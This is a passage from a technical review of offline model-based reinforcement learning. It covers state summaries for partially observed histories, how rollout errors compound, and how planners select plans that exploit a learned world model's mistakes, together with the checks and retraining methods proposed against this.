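$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal H|H^3}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal H|H^2}{N}$$

Here $C^*$ is a coverage ratio, the largest factor by which any history and action is more frequent under the best policy than in the data, and $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with $H$. With ten possible observations and 20 steps, there are more than $10^{20}$ histories. Hong and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the number of histories in the worst case, because an algorithm can only act at random at a history it has never seen, unless it can generalise from other histories.

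Their remedy is a learned summary that discards irrelevant parts of the past. To decide which histories may share a summary, they use a *bisimulation metric*:

$$d(\tau,\tau')=|r(\tau)-r(\tau')|+W_1\big(P(\cdot|\tau),P(\cdot|\tau')\big)$$

Its first term compares the expected rewards after the two histories. The second is the Wasserstein distance between their predicted futures, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one prediction into the other. Two histories are close if the same things are about to happen after both, even if their pasts differ. The program groups histories that lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the number of groups, $|\mathcal Z|$, replaces $|\mathcal H|$ in the bound. The bound also gains a term, $2H(\varepsilon+\text{largest error in the learned distances})$. Collecting more data for the policy cannot remove that term, so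 it cannot fix a summary that merges a loaded robot with an empty one.

The exact metric requires the true dynamics and the best policy, neither of which anyone has. In practice Hong and colleagues train a neural network to produce summaries whose distances match those computed from a learned model and the current policy. They tested this extra training objective on three tasks:

- In a grid world, the agent's first moves trip a switch that places the goal either in a safe corner or in one surrounded by lava, so the agent has to remember which way it went. A standard offline method often took the wrong path at the start. With the extra objective it took the right one.
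- In a maze seen through first-person images, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.71 when the agent started in a random room, and from 0.43 to 0.58 when it started in the room furthest from the goal. The first gain is small beside the reported standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.14.
- In the word game Wordle, the score barely changed, from −2.21 to −2.19. The standard method was already reducing the bisimulation objective there without being told to.

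Imitating the best recorded trajectories scored only 0.41 and 0.12 in the maze, well below what offline learning scored even without the extra objective. Ordinary networks evidently generalise somewhat across histories, and the exponential bound describes the worst case.

A learned summary can separate histories only if their futures differ in the data. A loaded parcel robot brakes more slowly in the corridor, so a good summary would reflect the load long before the robot reaches the ramp. In a hospital that never gives more than six doses of doxorubicin, however, heart failure is rare throughout treatment, so the data provide little basis for distinguishing a second dose from a sixth. Someone who knows the drug has to add the cumulative dose to the state.

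How the state is defined can greatly change the resulting policy. Gottesman and colleagues say that the clinical problem determines whether the state should include an intensive-care drug's last dose, its cumulative dose or every single dose. They also grouped patients' current measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. When they reran the clustering from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

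### The price of remembering

Adding the load to the delivery robot's state makes the per-step check useful again. The pair "on the ramp, carrying a parcel" has no data, so the check rejects the plan without looking at the whole trajectory. However, each recorded step now counts only for robots with the same load. Ten yes-or-no facts about the past would divide the 120,000 steps among 1,024 combinations, leaving an average of about 117 steps for each, spread over the whole building.

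For doxorubicin, adding just the cumulative dose to the state leaves few comparable patients at high doses. The log of Swain and colleagues holds 3,570 doses, but only 7 patients were still at risk at 700 mg/m², and the standard error of the 48% estimate is 9.4 percentage points. The cumulative dose also leaves out relevant history. An earlier analysis they discuss found less heart failure when patients received the drug weekly instead of every three weeks, and Pfizer's instructions count previous doses of related drugs towards the total. Adding the dosing schedule and related drugs to the state leaves even fewer comparable patients.

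Keeping the entire history requires the most data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that most of the methods it surveys then lose their advantage over reweighting whole trajectories, the approach that left Gottesman and colleagues with 25 patients. An exact alternative is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden condition given everything observed so far. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), it summarises the history adequately for choosing actions. The delivery robot would keep a single probability that it is loaded and update it each time it brakes, but computing this requires knowing how load affects braking. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) uses the distance between beliefs to pool data from similar histories, which can avoid exponential growth when the beliefs have enough structure.

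Even a tiny hidden state can make off-policy evaluation hard if the recorded policy depends on the past. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a case with two corridors that look the same. An agent that goes straight from the start enters one of them and stays there as long as it keeps going straight, but the log doesn't show which one. Passing through a gate puts the agent in a known corridor. Only the reward at the end depends on the corridor, and the task is to estimate the value of going straight at every step.

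The data easily meet the usual standards. From the second step on, the agent is in each corridor at least a third of the time, and the recorded policy gives every action a probability of at least one sixth after any history, so sequential positivity holds comfortably. But only episodes without gates contain information about where the first step led, and they make up a share $\tfrac13(\tfrac23)^{H-2}$ of the data, about one in 22,000 when $H$ is 24. Jajoo proves that the number of episodes needed therefore grows in proportion to $(3/2)^H$. Being right nine times out of ten takes 43 episodes for 4 steps, 1,110 for 12 and 143,982 for 24.

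Adding the last gate to the state makes the state complete. A per-step check would then show the problem, because the plan spends all its time in the state "no gate so far", which becomes rarer with every step. However, the data are still as scarce as before. Recording the missing fact works much better, because if the log shows the corridor at the second step, four episodes are enough at any length.

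## Compounding rollout error

Suppose the log records the load and everything else that matters, so P1 holds, and the model predicts every supported step to within a centimetre, so P2 holds too. A long plan can still go wrong, because errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones. P3 is the assumption that the accumulated error stays small.

### How fast errors can grow

Let $F$ be the real dynamics, without randomness for simplicity, and let $e_t=\|\hat s_t-s_t\|$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $t$ steps of the same action sequence. The next difference has two parts:

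$$\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}=\underbrace{f(\hat s_t,a_t)-F(\hat s_t,a_t)}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{F(\hat s_t,a_t)-F(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{inherited error}}$$

The new error is the model's mistake at the predicted state, which we assume is at most $\varepsilon$. The inherited error comes from starting in the wrong place. If the real system never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$ in one step, the inherited error is at most $Le_t$, so $e_{t+1}\le\varepsilon+Le_t$. The robot measures its first state, so $e_0=0$, and applying the inequality $H$ times gives

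$$e_H\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\cdots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

For $L=1$ the sum is simply $H\varepsilon$. The table gives the result for 50 steps, or 25 seconds of driving for the delivery robot.

| Stretch factor $L$ | Largest possible error after 50 steps | Typical error if each step's error is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10ε | 2.3ε |
| 1 | 50ε | 7.1ε |
| 1.1 | 1,164ε | 256ε |

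With an error of one centimetre per step, the largest possible error is 10 centimetres in the first row, half a metre in the second and more than 11 metres in the third. A robot sliding along a guide rail has $L$ below 1, because the rail pushes it back into line. On an open floor $L$ is about 1, since a robot that starts too far left stays too far left. Anything that needs balancing has $L$ above 1.

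The factor can also change during a plan, in which case the order of the steps affects the bound. Suppose a plan has 40 steps on open floor ($L=1$) and ten along a rail that halves any deviation ($L=0.5$). The bound is about $2\varepsilon$ if the rail comes last and about $42\varepsilon$ if it comes first. A check that scores each step separately gives both orders the same score.

Collisions produce the largest factors. Of two robots a centimetre apart, one may clear a door frame and the other hit it.

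### Supported predictions, unsupported reality

The bound requires the model to be accurate at the predicted states, which are the states a support check examines. Adding and subtracting $f(s_t,a_t)$ instead gives the same bound with the model's stretch factor in place of the system's. Engineers can limit the model's factor during training, but this version requires the model to be accurate at the real states, which nobody knows in advance.

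Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the bound for random dynamics as well, and show that it cannot be improved for deterministic linear systems. They can use the smaller of the two factors because they assume that the model is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at every state and action. A check on predicted states justifies a much weaker assumption, so a planner that relies on such a check has to use the real system's factor.

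For example, a two-wheeled robot has to balance. With its motors off, its tilt grows each step by 10% plus a tenth of a degree from an off-centre battery. The model has learned the 10% growth but not the effect of the battery. The log covers tilts of up to 10 degrees. A plan starts with the robot upright and leaves the motors off for 50 steps.

The model predicts that the robot will stay perfectly upright. All 50 steps pass the check because "upright, motors off" is a common entry in the log. The model's error at each step is only a tenth of a degree, but these errors compound. The real tilt after $t$ steps is $1.1^t-1$ degrees, which exceeds 10 degrees at step 26. From then on, the real robot is outside the data and falling. A stricter threshold for single steps would not help, because the predicted robot is still in one of the best-covered states.

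Checking longer windows would help here, because no recorded robot stayed upright for 30 steps with its motors off. So a sequence that never appears in the recordings can be a warning even when the state is complete, but a weak one, since most harmless plans are also new over 30 steps.

The opposite mismatch, where the predicted states leave the data but the real ones don't, is easier to notice. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that an ordinary network's predictions for a simulated running robot exploded after about ten steps. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values and so limits how far one prediction can move the state, fixed this and made the errors much smaller. But their guarantee limits only the size of the predicted movement, and a prediction of plausible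 size can still be wrong, as with the balancing robot.

### Random and systematic errors

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. If each step's error were independent and equally likely to point either way, the errors would partly cancel, and their typical total would be $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+L^2+L^4+\cdots+L^{2(H-1)}}$, shown in the last column of the table. On open floor, 50 random errors of one centimetre each typically add up to about 7 centimetres.

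A learned model's errors are rarely so independent. A deterministic network makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, and usually similar errors for similar inputs. If the model slightly overestimates the robot's speed in the corridor, the predicted robot gets further ahead of the real one at every step. A planner also tends to choose plans that look good because of the model's errors.

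More data reduces random errors but may not reduce systematic ones. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for stable linear systems and models that use only the latest observation. If that observation is the complete state, the avoidable part of the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ recorded steps. If part of the state is hidden, some error remains however much data there is.

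In one example, disturbances in the real system eventually shrink by 10% per step, but in a one-step model fitted to unlimited data they shrink by only 1%. They therefore last about ten times too long in a rollout. A violation of P1 that looks minor over one step can cause a large failure of P3.

### Measurements of error growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) report in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* that whether errors grow depends mainly on the system. They simulated linear systems with three state variables and an adjustable degree of stability, trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. It got much worse as the system approached instability, and in unstable systems it grew too fast to plot. Extra noise raised the error without making it grow faster. Going from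 3 to 81 state variables did not speed up the growth either, provided the dynamics stayed comparable.

The design inflated these errors by making the effect of the actions change at random from one trajectory to the next, so no model could learn it. Without actions, the errors fell about a hundredfold, though their growth looked similar.

Lambert and colleagues note that by the time the error levels off, the predictions are in most cases already useless for control. On the simple linear systems, even a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the networks, and its error cannot compound because it ignores its input.

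*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) tested four kinds of world model on simulated physics with complete states and no randomness, so P1 held by construction. Each model received 10 real steps and then predicted 90 more from the actions alone. For a spinning object, the mean squared error was 342 for a recurrent network, 64 for a transformer, 2.3 for a diffusion model and 0.6 for MoSim, a model that learns equations of motion. Yet MoSim's error grew exponentially as rollouts got longer, while the other models' errors grew less, so accuracy over a few steps is a poor guide to how fast errors will grow. Li and colleagues suggest that the other models gradually lose information about where the rollout started and rely instead on the general dynamics they have learned.

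Short tests can miss large differences between models for the same reason. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replays recorded robot actions through three models for 100 steps. The models' predictions looked about equally good early on, but by step 100 one model's predictions were badly corrupted in all three trajectories from a set of long household-style tasks. The comparison covered only six trajectories and relied on inspecting images.

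### When actions depend on the state

The bound applies to a fixed action sequence. If a policy chooses each action from the current state, an error in the state also changes the actions, and this feedback can make errors grow in a system that is stable by itself.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study programs that imitate an expert, not world models. They assume that the expert's policy and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and that small disturbances die out exponentially, with or without the expert in control. The learner has only the expert's recorded trajectories, does not know the dynamics and cannot experiment. Here, a "simple" imitator is one whose actions depend smoothly on the state, apart from noise that is the same in every state. They prove that in some problems of this kind, every simple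 imitator makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the errors achievable on the expert's data.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. The learner cannot tell from the data which system is real, so whatever it copies will destabilise one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands led to larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy.

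More complicated policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time or those whose randomness depends on the state, can avoid this result. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's trajectories can avoid exponential growth in error.

A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem, so the theorem does not show that planning with an accurate model must fail. But when a learned policy picks the actions during the rollout, the machine's stability does not guarantee that rollout errors will stay small.

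### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stop the rollout early. Many methods start short rollouts from recorded states throughout the dataset, so they cover late stages of a task without long predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a method that trains stably on more than 150 tasks with 15-step rollouts. For the delivery robot, 15 steps cover less than eight seconds of a five-minute drive, so something else has to estimate the rest. Short rollouts also cannot show whether a 600-step plan works as a whole.

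A *multi-step model* predicts the result of several actions directly from the starting state. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a separate function for each number of steps up to $H$. These functions always start from a real state, whereas a one-step model may receive predicted states that could never occur. The main term in their bound on the error in predicted total reward grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

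The drawback is that a ten-step model takes ten actions as input, so its accuracy depends on window support. Recorded examples of any given sequence of actions become scarce as sequences get longer, as in the earlier example with 10,000 episodes. A multi-step model makes P3 easier to satisfy but P2 harder. Somalwar and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off. With complete states, rolling out a one-step model has the lowest error once there is enough data. With hidden state, direct multi-step prediction has the lowest systematic error.

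A compromise is to predict in chunks of several steps. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts ten steps at a time, so a 100-step rollout takes ten calls. The method chooses among action sequences from a network that imitates the recorded ones, which is a rough window check on the actions. It succeeded 99% of the time on a long button puzzle and 30% on stacking eight cubes, while no other model-based method exceeded 1% on either. A chunk length of 25 did worse than 10 because predicting so many steps at once is hard. The method never succeeded in a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, where the best method without a model reached 82%. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the abrupt changes in motion when feet touch the ground.

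Engineers can also train a one-step model on its own rollouts by feeding its predictions back in and comparing each result with the recorded state, so the model learns to correct its earlier errors. In the analysis by Somalwar and colleagues, this method falls between the other two approaches in random error when states are complete and in systematic error when states are hidden. Because true outcomes are available only for action sequences in the log, this training cannot correct errors that first appear when a planner tries a new sequence.

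Another option is to predict a distant state or a whole sequence without feeding any predicted state back in. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests this with models that describe the world in text. After a made-up fact was inserted into the state, a recursive rollout kept carrying it forward, while the fact's effect faded in the non-recursive model. But avoiding recursion does not guarantee good plans. Diffuser, which generates entire trajectories at once, succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on each of the six large tasks in the comparison by Park and colleagues.

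Replanning resets the error to zero at every measurement. The balancing robot would measure a tilt of a tenth of a degree after one step and correct it. But replanning does not help if the first action is irreversible, such as driving onto a staircase, and the error that made it look safe occurs 40 steps later in the rollout.

### Short or long rollouts

If errors accumulate, short rollouts should produce better policies. In offline reinforcement learning the evidence is mixed, because short rollouts have a problem of their own. A program that rolls the model out for $H$ steps estimates the value of a state as

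$$\hat r_0+\gamma\hat r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1}+\gamma^H V(\hat s_H)$$

The model predicts the rewards $\hat r_t$, and the last term is a learned estimate of the total reward after the rollout. That estimate is often far too high for untried behaviour. With $\gamma=0.99$, its weight is 95% after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. A longer rollout therefore reduces the error from this estimate but adds error from the model.

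Ni and colleagues therefore let rollouts run as long as a per-step check allows. They train 100 models and stop a rollout when the models disagree more about a predicted state-action pair than about any pair in the data. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the longest rollouts reached between 256 and 1,000 steps. On 12 simulated walking and running datasets, the average score was 80.1, close to the best competing method's 83.6. Stricter checks lowered the score to 69.6 when rollouts stopped at the 99.9th percentile of disagreement in the data, 45.1 at the 99th and 22.5 at the 90th. Ni and colleagues attribute the drop to inflated value estimates caused by the shorter rollouts.

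On one of these datasets, disagreement also tracked accumulated error, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This may not hold for other models, since Berger and colleagues found disagreement unreliable for long rollouts in a different type of model. The method did poorly in ant mazes, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based competitor, which Ni and colleagues attribute to narrow data, contact with the ground and sparse rewards. They also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a team with only a fixed log. A policy can also score well even if many details of a 500-step prediction are wrong.

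Other results differ on whether longer rollouts help. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, longer rollouts gave better policies throughout the range tested. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares horizons of 5, 10 and 20 steps. In an ant maze with goal-directed data, success was 88%, 93% and 94%, differences no larger than the variation between runs, though learning was faster with the longest horizon. With data from undirected play, success at manipulating objects fell from 96% to 93% and then 87%. On a puzzle, success rose from 65% to 93%, then fell to 26% when the horizon doubled from 10 to 20 steps.

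## Plans chosen by an optimiser

The bounds on rollout error assume that the model errs by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. Engineers usually know only the average error on held-out recordings, in which each kind of step appears as often as the operators took it. A planner selects steps for their low predicted cost, so it may repeatedly use a kind of step that is rare in the recordings. P2 then depends on the model's accuracy on that kind of step.

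Suppose the delivery robot's model is accurate to one centimetre on 999 of every 1,000 recorded steps. The other step is a tight turn, where the model predicts the robot will get half a metre further than it does. These turns raise the average error only from 1 to 1.05 centimetres. A 50-step plan drawn randomly from the log has a 5% chance of containing one, but a search for the shortest route may include one at every corner. The log contains about 120 such turns, so a per-step check accepts them all.

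### Why a low predicted cost is suspect

Write the predicted cost of a candidate plan as $\hat c=c+e$, where $c$ is its true cost and $e$ is the model's error. The search ranks candidates by $\hat c$, so it keeps plans that are good and plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose that in one round of the search $c$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If one candidate's predicted cost is lower than another's, the share of the difference that is real is, on average,

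$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

In the first round of the cross-entropy method (CEM), the candidates are random and their true costs vary widely. If the spread of true costs, $\sigma_c$, is three times the spread of prediction errors, $\sigma_e$, 90% of a predicted advantage is real. Each round narrows the distribution, so the candidates' true costs become more alike. If the errors still vary as much as before, the real share falls to 50% when $\sigma_c$ equals $\sigma_e$ and to 10% when $\sigma_c$ is a third of $\sigma_e$, at which point the search is mostly selecting for error.

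For this reason Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, warn that a model's average accuracy does not establish its accuracy on the trajectories a planner selects. In one search, on a task where an agent has to push a T-shaped block into place, they found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's demonstration, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. Their own planner starts from actions proposed by a network trained on recordings, measures the distance to the goal in two ways instead of one, uses a different optimiser, and puts a limit on the actions. It raised average success over four tasks from 77.0% to 96.5%. Without the second distance measure it still reached 91.0%, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

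The planner's candidates can be a problem before any selection takes place. Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-JEPA*, compared a model's error on recorded action sequences with its error on the random sequences that start a search, and found the second several times larger. They then trained models on codes for short action sequences, or "skills". A random code decodes into actions that resemble the recorded ones for the current state. For goals 80 steps away, this raised average success from 42% to 62%. They also prove a bound for every state $s$:

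$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{q}[e]+B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $e$ is the size of the prediction error, $B$ is the largest value it can take, $\pi_0$ is the distribution of the planner's first candidates, and $q$ is the distribution of skills in the data at $s$. The KL divergence measures how much $\pi_0$ and $q$ differ. If they are identical, the model is as accurate on the first candidates as on the data.

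The bound covers only those first candidates and a single prediction, and it no longer applies once the search starts to select. In a task with two rooms, picking the best of one round of random skills succeeded in 94% of attempts at the longest distance. Refining the choice over several rounds lowered this to 69%.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tracked this decline through each round of the search. An adversarial example is an input optimised until a network produces a confident but wrong output, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a cat. When the model predicts that a plan will reach the goal, Tian and colleagues call the plan *genuine* if it does and *adversarial* if it doesn't. Using published world models and planners, they executed the current plan in the simulator after every round,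 always from the original starting point.

In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The search draws 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 30. With the model DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. With another model, LeWM, success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

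These totals understate the damage, because gains on some problems can offset losses on others. Tian and colleagues define the *adversarial rate* as the share of problems solved by the plan from at least one round that the final plan then fails. It was 52% on Wall, 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom. In all 82 cases on Wall and Cube where they could compare the two plans, the final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that worked.

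They also executed 50 candidates from a round to measure how much of a predicted advantage was real. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true costs in round 10, but only 44% in round 20.

Clipping every action to the range found in the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The plans that fail on Cube combine actions that are each within range into a sequence that the model mispredicts. Clipping also lowered the success rate on Cube and TwoRoom.

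Measures of how unfamiliar a plan looked detected failing plans poorly. Detectors like these are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance from the last predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63, and the predicted cost reached 0.51 and 0.55. The search selects plans that are predicted to end at the goal, and the goal is an ordinary state, so the predicted end looks familiar in both successful and failing plans.

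The per-step check described earlier scores each action together with the state in which the robot takes it, and none of these tests does quite that. For example, a full-speed command may be within range but have no precedent beside a wall. The results do show that checking separately whether actions and predicted states are familiar is a poor way to predict whether an optimised plan will work.

### Reading the actions back

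The *round-trip check* of Tian and colleagues tests whether a plan's actions can be recovered from the states the model predicts for it. A small extra network, trained on recorded frames, takes two consecutive states and estimates which actions lead from the first to the second. If its estimates for the predicted states differ from the planned actions, the model has predicted a movement that the planned actions don't normally produce.

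The models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions, so the network can't recover the individual actions. In an open room, two steps right and three steps up lead to the same place in any of their ten orders. The states before and after the block therefore determine the sum of the five actions but not their order. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A network trained to predict the individual actions had an $R^2$ of −0.04, no better than always predicting the average. Penalising mismatches in individual actions would therefore lower the scores of good plans because of an order that no network could recover.

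The check therefore penalises only differences between the sums:

$$r=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are the model's internal descriptions of the predicted states before and after block $t$, $g$ is the extra network, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in the block, and $H$ is the number of blocks. The planner then minimises $\hat c+\lambda r$. It prefers a genuine plan to an adversarial one when

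$$\lambda\,(r_{\text{adv}}-r_{\text{gen}})>\hat c_{\text{gen}}-\hat c_{\text{adv}}$$

The adversarial plan has a lower predicted cost, so its mismatch has to exceed the genuine plan's by enough to outweigh that difference. The penalty therefore doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably, as long as it tends to be larger for them.

With the check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. On Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%, and 80% of a predicted advantage was still real in round 20. A version that penalises single actions, following the earlier method ACID, reached 64% on Wall and 71% on Cube. Stopping the search at its best round would have given 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube, and tripling the number of candidates gave no significant gain. The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time.

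Replanning hides much of the problem. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds. With two successive plans, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

This check on transitions compares only neighbouring predicted states. If it repairs a plan, at least part of the fault was therefore visible in a single block and did not depend on the whole sequence.

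### Wrong labels and sound planners

The high adversarial rate on Wall comes from an error in the published training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, and the adversarial plans exploit this with actions that are too large. The held-out data contain the same error, so the model's error on them looked normal. A support check would not have caught the problem either, because the mislabelled steps are as common as any others.

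Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, which lowered the adversarial rate to 5% and raised success to 82%. That is somewhat better than the 76% they got by adding the round-trip check to the faulty model, though the difference may be due to chance. Bad data thus partly explains the largest failure in the study, but they identify no comparable cause for the failures on Cube or on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm.

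The tests covered thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The planners included CEM and MPPI, which averages the candidates and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

| Model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
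| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

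In the last six rows, the search rarely replaced a good plan with a bad one. The check did not significantly improve success there, and success was lower with it in five of the six rows. On Reacher the check helped only a little, perhaps because the effects of torques on an arm's joints are not additive.

A lower prediction error does not reliably mean a lower adversarial rate. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, its error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. To find out whether a planner is affected, they recommend running it on about 50 problems and executing the plan from every round. That is easy in a simulator, but the delivery robot would have to carry out up to 30 plans per problem, and some would drive it into glass.

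### Gradients and exploitation

A planner can also improve a plan by following the gradient of the predicted cost, which might lead it to errors in the learned model that random sampling would find only by chance. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for this effect in two simulated tasks where a robot has to reach goals without touching hazards. The planner starts from a plan found by a small sampling search. It replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around that plan, finds the best plan for this simpler problem, and repeats from the new plan.

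Younger compared the total reward the model predicted for each plan with the reward the robot received. The predictions were too high for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 with plans of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with plans of 30 steps. The gradient-based planner's excess was within the range of the sampling planners at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, which is well within the margin of error. When the gradient-based planner started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one, it had the largest excess of any planner at 20 and 30 steps. These results therefore give no evidence that gradients make exploitation worse when the search starts from a sampled plan.

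That result compares planners that all search the same kind of model, so it doesn't show that any of them is free of the problem. An excess of 2 is large when whole episodes earned about 2.3 on average with 20-step plans. Younger attributes the general optimism to the estimate of future reward, which training deliberately fits to better-than-average outcomes. The robot also replanned at every step, so the reward it received came from many plans, while Tian and colleagues executed each plan to the end. The evidence covers two tasks, with one trained model per setting.

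The same study's safety result is more encouraging. Its model includes a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard. With a safety margin of at least 10 centimetres, 93 to 98% of each planner's violations came soon after a plan that this estimate had marked as unsafe. The planners executed these plans because they had found nothing safer and had no fallback. The estimate identified most of the bad plans, but the training data were unusually rich in failures. On the harder task, only 329 of 3,442 recorded trajectories ran to their full length without a violation. The delivery robot's data contain no such record of failures because its operators are careful.

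### Penalties for unfamiliar states

Penalising novelty improved planning in Jing and Boularias's experiments, which may seem odd if novelty scores can barely distinguish failing plans from successful ones. They added the reconstruction error of each predicted state to the cost of a plan. The table shows how each penalty weight they tried changed the average distance from the desired arrangement, compared with no penalty.

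| Weight of the penalty | Granules | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Eleven of the twelve results with a penalty are better than the result without one, so the gain does not depend entirely on picking the best weight, though its size varies with the weight. For the rope, the gain shrinks steadily as the weight grows, and Jing and Boularias suspect that a heavy penalty outweighs the goal. The cloth results vary irregularly, which may be chance, since each average covers only five scenes.

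The penalty probably worked partly because there was little training data. The cloth model learned from only 100 random trajectories of five frames each, so a search could easily reach states outside that data, and the penalty discouraged this. Timing also matters, because a penalty acts on every candidate in every round and only has to shift the ranking, whereas the detectors on Wall and Cube had to assess plans that the search had already optimised to look good. On Wall, Tian and colleagues also tried penalising disagreement among five models, which raised success from 39% to 61%, a smaller gain than the round-trip check produced.

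Familiarity penalties can keep a search away from regions where the model has no data, but they are much weaker against errors in regions where it has data. They also bias the search against every unseen state, including useful ones, as Jing and Boularias acknowledge.

### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

Engineers can also collect the missing data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* describes a procedure called Online World Modeling:

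1. Take the start and end of a recorded trajectory and let the planner find a plan between them.
2. Execute the planned actions in a simulator and record the states that really follow.
3. Add this corrected trajectory to the training data, train the model further and repeat.

The model is thus trained on the true outcomes of the actions that its errors made look good. On the block-pushing task, its error was larger on planned trajectories than on expert ones before retraining, and smaller afterwards.

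Planning improved much less than this suggests. The next table shows success rates for a gradient-based planner that replans as it goes. Its last row is for a second method, adversarial training.

| Model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Retrained on planned trajectories | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 94% | 94% |

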